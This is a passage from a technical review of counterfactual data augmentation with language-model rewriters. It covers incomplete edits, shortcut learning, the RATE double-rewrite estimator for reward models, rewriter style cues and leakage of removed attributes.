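In the originals, the spurious feature multiplied by the label averages +1. In the edited copies, the feature is the same but the label is reversed, so the product averages −1, and the average over the whole dataset is zero. The spurious feature's product with each robust feature also averages zero, so least squares gives the spurious feature no weight. The robust features changed with the label, so they still predict it. Their weights are 0.6/2 and 0.8/2, or 0.30 and 0.40.

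If the rewriter edits only the first feature, then z = (−1.2, 0, 0). The second feature stays the same while the label reverses, just as the spurious feature does, so least squares gives both a weight of zero. The first feature gets a weight of 0.6/1.36, or 0.44.

The table shows how these students do in new settings. The paper measures error as the average squared difference between a student's total and the total of the student with complete edits, in a setting where the spurious feature averages zero for both labels. The accuracies and the last two rows follow from the same model but are not in the paper.

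| Training data | Weights | Error | Accuracy if the spurious feature is uninformative | Accuracy if its relation to the label reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.20, 0.27, 0.33 | 0.17 | 76% | 50% |
| Both robust features edited | 0.30, 0.40, 0 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| Only the first edited | 0.44, 0, 0 | 0.24 | 73% | 73% |
| Only the second edited | 0, 0.49, 0 | 0.11 | 79% | 79% |
| Each edited in half the pairs | 0.24, 0.27, −0.09 | 0.05 | 83% | 89% |

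When the spurious feature is uninformative, a student trained on pairs that edit only the first feature does slightly worse than one trained without pairs. When the spurious feature's relation to the label reverses, the student trained on these pairs does much better. If half the pairs edit one robust feature and half edit the other, the student does almost as well as with complete edits, so varying the edits across pairs can make up for each edit being incomplete. (The 89% comes from the small negative weight, which would lower accuracy wherever the training correlation still held.)

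Joshi and He also give a general condition under which incomplete edits do worse than none. When the squared averages of the robust features add up to 1, as they do here, the condition is that the edited features account for less than (1 + √13)/6 of that total, or about 0.767. However, the proof in the appendix omits a term for the correlation between edited and unedited robust features in the test data, which exists because both depend on the label. With the term included, the error is (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)), where a is the edited share, and the threshold falls to 0.5, so incomplete edits still do harm, but in fewer cases. The second feature's share is 0.64, below the published threshold, yet editing it alone gives a smaller error than using no pairs.

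### Training on one kind of edit

Real sentences aren't labelled with their robust features, so Joshi and He used the type of edit as a stand-in for them. They sorted the human-written inference pairs of Kaushik and colleagues by rule into six types of edit. They then trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, and compared this with training on 1,400 unedited SNLI examples. The table shows accuracy in per cent on each type of edit.

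| Training data | Words replaced | Text inserted | Phrases replaced | Numbers changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Text inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

The student trained on word replacements and the student trained on insertions each did best on the kind of edit it was trained on. The student trained on insertions scored 67.8% on word replacements, compared with 75.2% for the student trained without edits. Training on phrase replacements carried over better to other kinds of edit, probably because phrase replacement is a broad category that overlaps with them.

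The harm is less certain than this table suggests. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the experiment with five different samples of the data. The student trained on word replacements had been worse than the comparison on all five unfamiliar kinds of edit, but on average across the new samples it was better on all five. The student trained on insertions still did worse on four of the five, though by less. On word replacements it scored 71.1% against 75.1%, and on negation 57.8% against 66.8%. (The negation test has only 80 examples.)

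Adding more ordinary data removed most of the remaining harm. When edits of one kind made up a tenth of 7,000 examples, no student scored more than 1.5 points below the comparison on any kind of edit. This is consistent with the linear model, because the unedited features still correlate with the label in ordinary examples.

Training on one type of edit can also improve accuracy on others. The researchers ran a similar test on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Adding word replacements to the training data raised accuracy on phrase replacements from 69.0% to 80.8% and on changed numbers from 61.0% to 70.8%. But adding negation changes slightly lowered accuracy on word and phrase replacements.

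To test the effect of variety directly, Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and added kinds of edit one at a time. Accuracy on MNLI, an inference dataset with text from a wider range of sources, rose as the number of kinds grew. Adding more pairs from the same collection helped much less. The pairs beat the same amount of unedited data on MNLI up to about 2,000 examples, after which the unedited data did better. The researchers conclude that collecting more pairs added new kinds of edit too slowly.

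The effect of the pairs also depends on the student's pretraining. BERT scored about the same on MNLI when trained on the pairs as on unedited data (60.2% against 59.7%), but RoBERTa scored lower with the pairs (70.0% against 73.8%). A student with more pretraining may already use many robust features, so the pairs can help it less and harm it more.

### How pairs can strengthen a shortcut

Negation is an easy way to write a contradiction, and the original SNLI writers used it often. Most hypotheses containing "no" or "not" were contradictions before editing, and the share was even higher in the counterfactual pairs. Joshi and He tested the effect by adding "and false is not true" to the end of each hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. Students trained on the pairs scored 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for students trained on the same amount of unedited data. On ordinary MNLI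 examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, the two groups scored 55.7% and 63.3%, respectively.

Each of these edits may be correct. Adding "not" to reverse a hypothesis's meaning is a relevant change, but the student's only evidence is that the word appears in one member of the pair and not the other. If most pairs that add "not" end in a contradiction, the word alone becomes a good predictor of that label.

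Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, had already trained RoBERTa on this dataset's 8,300 original and revised examples and compared the result with training on 8,300 ordinary ones. On MNLI, the students trained on pairs did better than those trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than those trained on the ordinary examples. On the negation test, they did worse than even the students trained on the originals alone.

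Huang and colleagues also counted the distinct four-word sequences in each training set and found 42,500 in the counterfactual set and 60,200 in the ordinary one. A minimal edit repeats most of an existing sentence, so the student learns less about language in general from it than from a new example. Huang and colleagues conclude that pairs have no obvious value as training data if a worker takes as long to write an edit as to write a new example. The large gains that Kaushik and colleagues reported on film reviews were mostly in a network with no pretraining.

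### Do models edit more narrowly than people?

GPT-3 seems to have edited only some of the relevant features when it chose its own edits. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) had it rewrite MNLI hypotheses with and without a list of words from the counterfactuals that CORE's search program had found. Without the list, GPT-3 changed "My taxes are $135" to "My taxes are not $135". With the list, it wrote "My taxes are probably over $135".

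Dixit and colleagues sorted the edits with a set of rules. Among the edits the rules could classify, about 24% of those made without the search program changed a negation and 37% replaced single words. With the program, the shares were 15% and 23%. Joshi and He sorted human-written edits with rules from the same source, and only about 3% changed a negation. The comparison is rough because Dixit and colleagues only turned entailment into contradiction and back, which makes negation more likely, while people also wrote neutral versions.

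The student trained on the wider edits also did better on HANS, a test of whether a model mistakes shared words for entailment. Accuracy was 68.2% without pairs, 64.4% with GPT-3's unaided pairs and 72.6% with CORE's. Wrong labels may explain part of the difference. About 40% of CORE's inference pairs had the wrong label, and the paper gives no comparable figure for unaided GPT-3. Additional words also don't automatically help. When Dixit and colleagues replaced their trained search program with one that matches keywords, HANS accuracy fell to 60.5%.

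Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3's edits were more varied than human edits, as measured by self-BLEU. Part of that variety came from their method, which chose where GPT-3 would edit and filtered out common negation words. Self-BLEU also measures only wording. A rewriter that replaced the verb in every sentence with a different verb would score well, but the student would still get no examples in which a number changes.

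The number of changed words is no better as a measure of range. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human edits of sexist and hateful posts with edits by Polyjuice, Flan-T5 (an open model from Google) and the 2023 version of ChatGPT. On sexist posts, people changed an average of 2.4 words, Polyjuice 1.7, Flan-T5 2.6 and ChatGPT 11.6. On hateful posts, people changed an average of 6.7 words and ChatGPT 14.5.

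Both people and ChatGPT often edited sexist posts by deleting the words for gender. A student trained on many such edits could learn that posts mentioning women are sexist, without learning much about what makes a remark sexist. Sen and colleagues warn that counterfactual pairs can strengthen the link between identity words and the harmful label, so that a classifier flags harmless posts about the same groups.

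Instructions can narrow the edits as well. *SALAD* (2025) finds the parts of speech that most affect a classifier's accuracy and tells the rewriter which words belong to them. For natural language inference, it only makes edits between entailment and contradiction, so the student gets no pairs that show the boundary with neutral. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini edit premises with a prompt that suggests changing the subject, the action or the setting. These suggestions suit SNLI, whose premises are image captions, but they give the rewriter little reason to change a quantity or a negation.

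### Which pairs train better students?

Several studies have trained students on both human-written and model-written pairs. One of them, *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022), abandoned minimal edits. It used versions of GPT-2 trained only on positive or only on negative sentences. The model writes a new sentence with the opposite sentiment but has to reuse the original's main concepts, such as "film" or "plot devices".

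In one positive review, a player complains of having to rent a Dreamcast to play a game but can't wait to buy it for the PS2. An older program that swaps words for their antonyms changed "unfortunately" to "fortunately", but the review stayed positive because that word didn't determine its overall sentiment. One version of the new method instead changed the ending so that the player couldn't recommend the game for the PS2.

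*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) also trained students on pairs written by OLMo2-7B, its smallest rewriter. The table shows these results alongside those of the earlier studies. The ranges cover iFlip's six kinds of feedback, each used alone, and the figures for Chen and colleagues are plain averages of seven tests designed to expose shortcuts.

| Study | Test | No pairs | Human-written pairs | Model-written pairs |
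|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixit and colleagues | Sentiment of tweets | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.1% |
| Dixit and colleagues | Film reviews edited by experts | 81.4% | 86.7% | 84.6% |
| Howard and colleagues | Amazon reviews | 90.4% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| Howard and colleagues | Sentiment of tweets | 77.9% | 80.3% | 78.7% |
| Howard and colleagues | Film reviews edited by workers | 92.1% | 96.1% | 94.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | Inference, seven tests | 74.8% | 77.8% | 79.9% |
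| Wang and colleagues | Film reviews edited by people | 50.1% | 91.3% | 71.1–90.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Inference, hypotheses edited by people | 33.9% | 57.0% | 33.8–36.9% |

Human-written pairs did better on every test set that people had made by editing, which may partly reflect habits that the training and test edits share. On sentiment in text from other sources, the results are mixed and the differences small. Howard and colleagues kept the size of the training set constant, so their results are a fair comparison. Chen and colleagues added about 65,000 examples with GPT-3's pairs but only about 8,000 with the human ones, so the higher average for GPT-3's pairs shows the benefit of adding more pairs and doesn't show that each pair is better.

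The inference result from the iFlip study shows the clearest advantage for human-written pairs. The paper describes these pairs as "marginally stronger", which fits the best film review results but not a 20-point lead. Students trained on OLMo2-7B's edited hypotheses did barely better than guessing among three labels. But OLMo2-7B is a small model, and the study doesn't separate the effect of narrow edits from that of wrong labels.

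In the same study's film review results, edits with similar flip rates differed greatly in how well they trained students. With each of the six kinds of feedback, 96% to 98% of OLMo2-7B's edits changed the classifier's label. But students scored only 71% to 72% on human-edited reviews when the feedback was the classifier's confidence or a written critique, compared with 90% to 91% when it was a list of influential words. The lists may have directed the rewriter to more of the relevant words, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

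Sen and colleagues trained every student on the same amount of data and tested the students on posts from other sources. For hate speech, human-written pairs worked best, followed by ChatGPT's. For sexism, the best training set mixed human-written pairs with pairs from all three models. This fits the linear model, where pairs that edit different features make up for one another's omissions. The hate speech result may have more to do with wrong labels than with the range of features edited. Two of the researchers checked samples by hand and found that 42% of ChatGPT's hate speech edits had not changed the label, compared with 14% of its sexism edits. The human-written pairs had already been checked by people.

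Allowing larger edits helps only up to a point. Howard and colleagues generated several versions of each sentence and compared training on those closest to the originals with training on those furthest away. The closer versions gave higher accuracy on expert-edited film reviews (89.3% against 88.4%) and on Amazon reviews (92.0% against 91.5%). When the researchers dropped the requirement to reuse concepts, GPT-2 wrote essentially new reviews, and accuracy fell on every test except ordinary IMDb reviews. A rewriter therefore needs room to change different relevant features, but the result still has to resemble the original. The labels in this study were also poor, since only about half of 50 hand-checked edits from the version of the method that kept more of the original text had changed the sentiment.

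The models in these comparisons are much weaker than current ones. Newer work uses better methods or models but does not compare them with people. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) covers reviews that may praise one thing, such as the food, and criticise another. On counterfactual test pairs, students scored 62.8% without training pairs, 64.1% with pairs from a word list, 68.7% with pairs from a prompted language model and 74.6% with language-model pairs that had also passed a set of checks. Switching from the word list to the language model therefore added 4.6 percentage points, and the checks added another 5.9.

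In the gpt-5-mini study, Román Jaimes chose SNLI hypotheses containing phrases that strongly predict a label, such as "nobody is", and had the model edit each premise without changing the hypothesis. After training on these pairs, a small student model, ELECTRA, got both members of a pair right 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%. The same procedure also produced the 468 test pairs, so this result does not show whether the student learned about features that gpt-5-mini rarely edits.

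Training on only the pairs and their originals also lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples from 89.4% to 84.1%. When Román Jaimes mixed in an equal number of ordinary examples, newly drawn for each pass through the data, accuracy fell only to 88.4% and the gain on the test pairs was the same. The ordinary examples may have preserved the student's use of features that the edits didn't change, as they seem to have done in Joshi and He's test with 7,000 examples.

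## Changes the rewriter makes without being asked

A rewriter can also change things it should have left alone. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten a film review, it also removed the HTML line-break tags. When they had it lengthen a question about comparing "an Orc IRL to WoW", it spelled out both abbreviations and left them spelled out when it shortened the question again.

The rewrite error from the first section measures how much such changes affect the score. It is the score of the actual rewrite minus the score of the ideal counterfactual. Suppose the ideal short review would score 5, but GPT-4o's version scores 6 because it also removed web tags, which the reward model penalizes. The error is then +1. An off-target change that doesn't affect the reward model's score adds nothing to the error, though it might affect another model's score.

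### What a reader of the pairs can see

People who read the pairs are good at spotting failed target edits, because they know what should have changed. Reber and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o sometimes answered a question it was supposed to rewrite, so they added an instruction not to. They also noticed that when a text had no sentiment to reverse, the model could add some, as when it rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to ask whether they should be "annoyingly the same size".

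An unrequested comma correction is harder to object to, because it usually improves the text and hardly matters in one pair. It becomes a problem when the rewriter does it in most pairs, and someone checking sentiment isn't tracking punctuation. Having a model score the pairs one at a time doesn't solve this, because a score can penalise a large change in one pair but can't show that the same small change appears in all of them. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), for example, GPT-5-mini adds or removes one property of an answer, and two models then rate 50 of the pairs from 1 to 10 for how minimal the edit is.

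Some changes are noticeable only across a whole collection of texts. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) used classifiers that guess an author's traits from a text. After language models had rewritten the texts, the classifiers more often predicted older authors and authors with stronger moral concerns.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues wanted to measure how much an attribute, such as length, affects a reward model's scores. The simplest estimate, which they call naive, is the average score of answers that have the attribute minus the average score of answers that lack it. If long answers also tend to be more helpful, this estimate mixes the effect of length with the effect of helpfulness.

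A rewriter can supply the missing member of each pair, but its errors then affect the estimate. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) has the rewriter change the rewritten text back, then compares the two rewrites. In the table, 1 means a text has the attribute and 0 means it doesn't. The table omits the prompt x to save space.

| Estimate | Original has the attribute | Original lacks the attribute |
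|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) |
| Double rewrite (RATE) | R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Label each original by whether it has the attribute.
2. Rewrite it to the opposite value.
3. Rewrite the result back to the original value.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
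5. Average these differences separately for originals that had the attribute and originals that lacked it, then combine the two averages in proportion to the size of each group.

The estimate doesn't use the original's score. The two averages in the last step are useful separately, because making helpful answers unhelpful may change the score by a different amount than making unhelpful answers helpful. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60.

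To test the method, the researchers chose an attribute that should not matter, which was whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then put typing errors into 30% of the words, but only in reviews that did start with a vowel. These are two of the reviews with their scores:

| Original begins | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
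| "My girlfriend once brought around The Zombie Chronicles" | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

GPT-4o changed the first review to start with "Great" and also corrected the spelling. The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would mean that an opening vowel greatly lowers the reward. The second rewrite starts with "It" again but keeps the correct spelling, so the double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

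For the second review, the single-rewrite estimate is 0 and the double-rewrite estimate is −0.1. Averaged over the two reviews, the estimates are −1.0 and −0.05, while the naive estimate is −2.4. (In search of a vowel, GPT-4o also turned the girlfriend into "an ex-girlfriend". She remained an ex in the second rewrite, so that change is in both of the texts that RATE compares.)

The double estimate for the first review equals the single estimate plus the change in score over the round trip, which is −5.6 − (−7.6) = +2.0. This change measures the second rewrite's error, because the ideal second rewrite would reproduce the original review, which starts with a vowel. RATE in effect assumes that the first rewrite, which has no ideal version to check against, had the same error on average.

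### Why the errors cancel

That assumption depends on two conditions. Reber and colleagues describe a text by its target attribute W, the features Z that rewriting preserves (such as topic and language), and the features ξ that it may change (such as spelling and punctuation).

The first condition is that the rewriter's errors do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Whether GPT-4o adds an opening vowel or removes one, it gives the text new spelling and punctuation drawn from the same distribution. The second is that these features add to the score without interacting with the others:

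R = A(W, Z) + B(ξ).

Let b be the average of B over the rewriter's own style. For an original that has the attribute, the expected scores are then

rewrite of the rewrite: A(1, Z) + b

rewrite: A(0, Z) + b.

Subtracting one from the other leaves A(1, Z) − A(0, Z), which is the effect of the attribute. The single-rewrite estimate also includes B(ξ) − b, the value of the original's style minus the value of the rewriter's style. In the review with the typing errors, this extra term accounts for all of the −2.0.

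The errors cancel on average but not within each pair, so RATE needs many examples. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. If the second condition fails, RATE may measure a different effect from the one in the original texts. For example, a reward model might penalise typing errors heavily in good answers and ignore them in bad ones. RATE would then measure the effect of quality in cleanly spelled text, which is larger than the effect in text full of typing errors.

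### Tests with a known answer

In the full experiment with vowels, the researchers varied the share of misspelled words. The naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the share rose, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

In a second test, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and estimated the effect of a review's length on the classifier's output. This effect should also be close to zero. At first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. They then changed the mix in steps until every positive review was long and every negative one short. As length and sentiment became more correlated, the naive estimate rose, the single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate did not move.

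A third test measured the effect of helpfulness while the researchers varied its correlation with complex language. Again the double-rewrite estimate was steadier than the other two, but the true effect is unknown in this case, and an estimate can be steady at the wrong value. The vowel test is the most convincing of the three, but it is also easy for RATE because there is no obvious reason for GPT-4o to correct spelling more in one direction than the other.

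For leading reward models of the time, RATE gave much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the naive estimate did, and larger effects of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artefact of naive measurement. The developers of one of the models had tried to correct several biases in another, including a preference for length. By RATE's estimate, that preference was smaller than it had seemed, and the developers may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

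Even a small effect of length on a reward model's scores is too large if people prefer the shorter answer, so finding a small effect doesn't show that the model weights length correctly. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who measured with double rewrites but trained on single ones, found that their reward models chose the longer answer far more often than people did.

### Where they do not cancel

One of the paper's examples breaks the first condition. A review of the film *Such a Long Journey* praises the photography and the acting, complains about a "jumble of subplots", and recommends the film to people interested in India. GPT-4o's negative version reverses the praise and keeps the complaint, leaving an entirely negative review. GPT-4o's positive version of that text reverses everything, so the subplots become "a rich tapestry" and the film is "highly recommended" to the same people.

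The ideal negative version would have been as mixed as the original. GPT-4o's is too negative, which probably makes its error ε₀ negative, and the positive version is too positive, which probably makes its error ε₁ positive. For an original that has the attribute, the estimates are

single rewrite = true effect − ε₀

double rewrite = true effect + ε₁ − ε₀.

When the rewriter exaggerates in both directions, rewriting twice gives a worse estimate than rewriting once. For example, if the errors were −0.5 and +0.5, the single-rewrite estimate would be 0.5 too high and the double-rewrite estimate would be 1.0 too high.

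In this example the change made little difference, because the reward model scored mixed and unmixed praise almost the same. The original scored 0.1127, the negative version 0.0898 and the final version 0.1131, so the two estimates are 0.0229 and 0.0232. But thousands of such pairs would give a student model very few reviews with reservations to train on.

The second rewrite can also fail outright, so RATE suits attributes that a rewriter can restore as easily as remove. One answer listed five hit songs from the early 2000s, with their chart positions. Told to make it less helpful, GPT-4o reduced it to "Here are some songs from the 2000s." Told to make that more helpful, it wrote a friendlier introduction but still listed no songs. Because the second rewrite had nothing to restore the list from, the double-rewrite estimate of the effect of helpfulness is 0.009, compared with a single-rewrite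 estimate of 0.043.

### One-sided and two-sided pairs

Reber and colleagues use their pairs only to measure reward models. The implications for training are an inference from their reasoning, though some experiments are relevant.

Suppose a team rewrites negative reviews into positive ones and trains a student on the originals and the rewrites. All of the positive reviews and none of the negative ones are then in the rewriter's style, so the style predicts the label perfectly. CLAIR's answer pairs have the same defect, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote every chosen answer. To avoid this, the team could start with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews and rewrite in both directions, as Kaushik and colleagues did with human editors. Or it could follow RATE by rewriting each positive rewrite back into a negative review and using that in place of the original.

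The table compares the three designs for two invented habits. The rewriter corrects all typing errors, which 40% of the originals contain. It also adds an exclamation mark to 30% of its positive rewrites, while the originals and negative rewrites have none. The accuracies come from the formula of Curci and colleagues and show how often a student could identify the positive review from that feature alone.

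| Design | Typing errors, negative and positive | Accuracy | Exclamation marks, negative and positive | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative originals, positive rewrites | 40% and 0% | 70% | 0% and 30% | 65% |
| Originals rewritten in both directions | 20% and 20% | 50% | 0% and 15% | 57.5% |
| Rewrites and rewrites of rewrites | 0% and 0% | 50% | 0% and 30% | 65% |

Both balanced designs remove typing errors as a cue, because the rewriter corrects them in either direction. Its changes to exclamation marks depend on the direction. Rewriting in both directions only halves their effect, since half of the positive reviews are still originals, and rewriting both members of a pair does nothing about them. Balancing therefore removes a cue fully only if the rewriter makes the same change in both directions. That condition failed for *Such a Long Journey*, and it limits training data as it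 limits RATE. CROME edits in both directions, but Srivastava and colleagues still added ties because the edits changed spurious features.

### How recognisable the style is

A cue matters only if the student can pick it up, and evidence suggests that a model's style is easy to learn. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written an answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With four smaller open models, accuracy was 96.3%, and it fell only to 93.0% when the researchers asked for short answers and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text. Shuffling the words of each answer hardly lowered accuracy, so much of the signal is in which words a model tends to use.

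Human writing is also more varied than model writing. In *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025), the average distance was 0.47 between two human texts, 0.30 between two model texts, and 1.60 between a human text and a model text. A student trained on model-written text therefore has a narrower range of writing to learn.

These figures come from texts that models wrote from scratch. The signal should be weaker in edited texts, depending on how much of the original the rewriter keeps.

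General-purpose detectors of model writing are much less reliable than this suggests. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) lists their faults, including overfitting to the models they learned from and wrongly flagging people who write in non-standard varieties of a language. But a student has an easier task, because it only has to recognise one rewriter and gets thousands of labelled examples. It may therefore still detect signs of the rewriter in a set of pairs where a public detector finds none.

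Sun and colleagues also found that when one model wrote all the answers with different sampling settings, a classifier could tell two settings apart at most 59.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. That supports having one rewriter produce both members of a pair. However, when another model paraphrased the answers, a classifier could still identify the original author more than 90% of the time. If a person wrote the good answers and a model wrote the bad ones, passing both through the same paraphraser will probably not hide who wrote which.

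### What happens in training

Fake news detection provides the clearest before-and-after comparison. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained classifiers on real news by people, fake news by people and fake news by ChatGPT. ChatGPT had written only fake stories, so its style predicted the fake label. RoBERTa-large, one of the classifiers, caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's fakes and 78% of the human ones. The researchers then had ChatGPT paraphrase real news stories, and the classifier labeled only 24% of the paraphrases as real.

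Adding paraphrased real news to the training data raised that figure to 91%. Accuracy on human-written fakes also rose, from 78% to 84%, which suggests that the classifier had not been using better evidence. The added stories also enlarged the training set, which may explain part of the second gain. Two of the researchers had compared samples of the paraphrases with the originals and rated them nearly the same for readability, credibility and journalistic style, but the slight differences had led the original classifier to reject three quarters of the paraphrased stories.

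Search engines provide a more extreme case. A retriever learns to rate passages by how well they answer a query, and it needs both right and wrong passages to train on. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the right passages were real documents, and a language model wrote some or all of the wrong ones. Some were counterfactuals that violated a single requirement of the query, for instance by describing events of 2017 when the query was about 2019. The score, averaged over four benchmarks, measures how near the top the right passages appear, with 100 as the best possible.

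| Wrong passages in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Real, similar to the query | 64.65 |
| Real, chosen at random | 62.81 |
| Model-written, ordinary prompt | 1.71 |
| Model-written, one requirement violated | 11.45 |
| Real, plus three from the ordinary prompt | 63.05 |
| Real, plus three with one requirement violated, and a penalty | 66.55 |

Zhang and colleagues give a likely explanation for the collapse, which is that the retriever learned to reject passages because they were model-written. That doesn't help in a search through real documents, where nothing is model-written. The model-written passages were also often vague or off the subject, but that can't explain the collapse, because random passages are further off the subject and worked almost as well as similar ones.

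When they mixed real and model-written passages, the model-written ones at first had more influence on each training step than the real ones. By the end, they had less than 1% of the real passages' influence, because the retriever had learned to reject them. The penalty in the last row counters this by spreading the scores of model-written passages over the same range as those of real ones. On the TriviaQA benchmark, the score was 56.75 with real passages alone and 53.16 with three ordinary model-written ones added. Better passages raised it to 57.61, the penalty alone to 57.11, and both together to 59.02.

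For assistants, the evidence is harder to interpret. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train six models to resist harmful requests. Attacks on the trained models succeeded 54% of the time on average when GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones, but 14% of the time when the model being trained wrote both and a reward model picked the better one. With GPT-4o's answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could separate chosen from rejected answers nearly perfectly.

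That pattern fits a shortcut, but a classifier ought to be able to separate safe answers from unsafe ones anyway. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses a better check, which gives the classifier only features of style, and such classifiers were right at most 65% of the time on its pairs. Wang and colleagues tried to find the cue by removing likely candidates from a similar set of mixed-author pairs. The attack success rate was 51% with the original pairs, 49% after matching the length of the answers, 60% after cleaning up the formatting, and 53% after matching relevance. Either the cue was something else or style was not the main problem.

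Wrong labels may be another cause. *InCo-DPO* (2025) also found that always taking the chosen answer from a stronger model did worse than using only the student's own answers, and it attributes this to cases where the student's answer was better. A difference in authorship is not always harmful, since Geng and colleagues improved an assistant using answers from two different models.

*Beyond Hallucinations* (2023), a study of models that describe images, offers the nearest example of a corrected counterfactual pair. The researchers had GPT-4 correct the false statements in a model's descriptions and used the corrected versions as the chosen answers. They found that the chosen and rejected descriptions differed mainly in GPT-4's style, not accuracy. They argue that this mismatch dominates the training step and makes training unstable, so they had GPT-4 rewrite the rejected descriptions too,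 leaving the errors in.

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) objects that both descriptions are then unlike anything the student would write, which may limit how well the training carries over to the student's own output. Rewriting in both directions avoids part of this problem because half of the texts remain originals, but only one text in each pair is then in the rewriter's style.

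## Traces of the removed concept that survive the rewrite

Passing both members of a pair through the same rewriter can reduce differences in style, but it doesn't remove traces of the old attribute that the rewriter leaves behind. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT a synthetic online comment about the ghost of an executed monarch who wanders the "ornate halls" of "Munich's Residenz", and asked it to hide where the commenter lived. ChatGPT changed the name to "a famous palace" and kept the rest, and a language model could still infer Munich. A participant in the same study did better by writing about a "local ghost story spot" where an executed man walks the halls.

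"Munich" is a direct mention of the attribute. "Residenz", a German word for a ruler's palace, is a proxy, a detail that tends to occur with the attribute but doesn't state it. The palace, the executed monarch and the ornate halls each fit many cities, but few cities fit all three. ChatGPT removed "Munich" and "Residenz" but left this combination.

Proxies for a removed concept can be hard to avoid. A dish may suggest where someone was born, and a dialect or an occupation may suggest class or gender. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), a study of how language models explain their answers, warns that deleting a person's race from a question may not work if the name stays, because a model can infer race from the name. Replacing the stated race with another is less likely to have this problem, since the model may use the stated race instead of guessing.

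Leakage is whatever an attacker can still recover about the removed attribute from the rewritten texts. To measure it, a researcher trains a classifier on some of the rewrites, using the attribute's original value as the label, and tests it on rewrites it has not seen:

leakage = AUROC − ½ = P[ f(x̃₁) > f(x̃₀) ] − ½.

Here f is the attacker's score, x̃₁ is a rewrite of a text that had the attribute, and x̃₀ is a rewrite of a text that lacked it. A value of zero means the attacker is guessing, and 0.5 means it always ranks the two correctly. Both texts have to be rewrites, because otherwise the attacker could tell them apart by the rewriter's style. A measured value is only a lower limit on the remaining trace, since a better attacker might detect more of it.

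### What a student learns from the leftovers

Suppose a team trains a student model to flag comments that reveal where someone lives. The team labels the Munich comment "revealing" and ChatGPT's version "not revealing". The executed monarch and the ornate halls appear under both labels, so the student learns to disregard them. In Joshi and He's linear model, too, a relevant feature gets no weight if it stays the same while the label flips. In the Munich example, the new label is also wrong, because those two clues still give the city away.

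A correctly labelled neutral pair can still teach too weak a lesson. In an invented example, a student learns from past hiring decisions that favoured men. Half the applicants are men (g = +1) and half are women (g = −1), and the decisions, also coded +1 and −1, have a correlation of 0.4 with g. Each recommendation letter contains a pronoun, which gives g exactly. The letter's wording has a correlation of r with g and is related to the decisions only through gender. A least-squares student puts a weight of 0.4 on the pronoun and none on the wording, because the wording adds no information beyond the pronoun.

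Now the team adds neutral pairs that swap the pronoun, keep the wording and require equal scores. The pronoun's weight falls to zero, and the weight on the wording rises from zero to 0.4r. The gap between the average scores of men and women, which was 0.8, becomes

0.8 × r².

If r is 0.3, the gap falls to 0.07 and the pairs have removed 91% of the bias. If r is 0.9, the gap falls only to 0.65. The student has learned to ignore pronouns in both cases, but how close that comes to ignoring gender depends on how much the rest of the letter reveals about gender.

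### Reviews without their edited words

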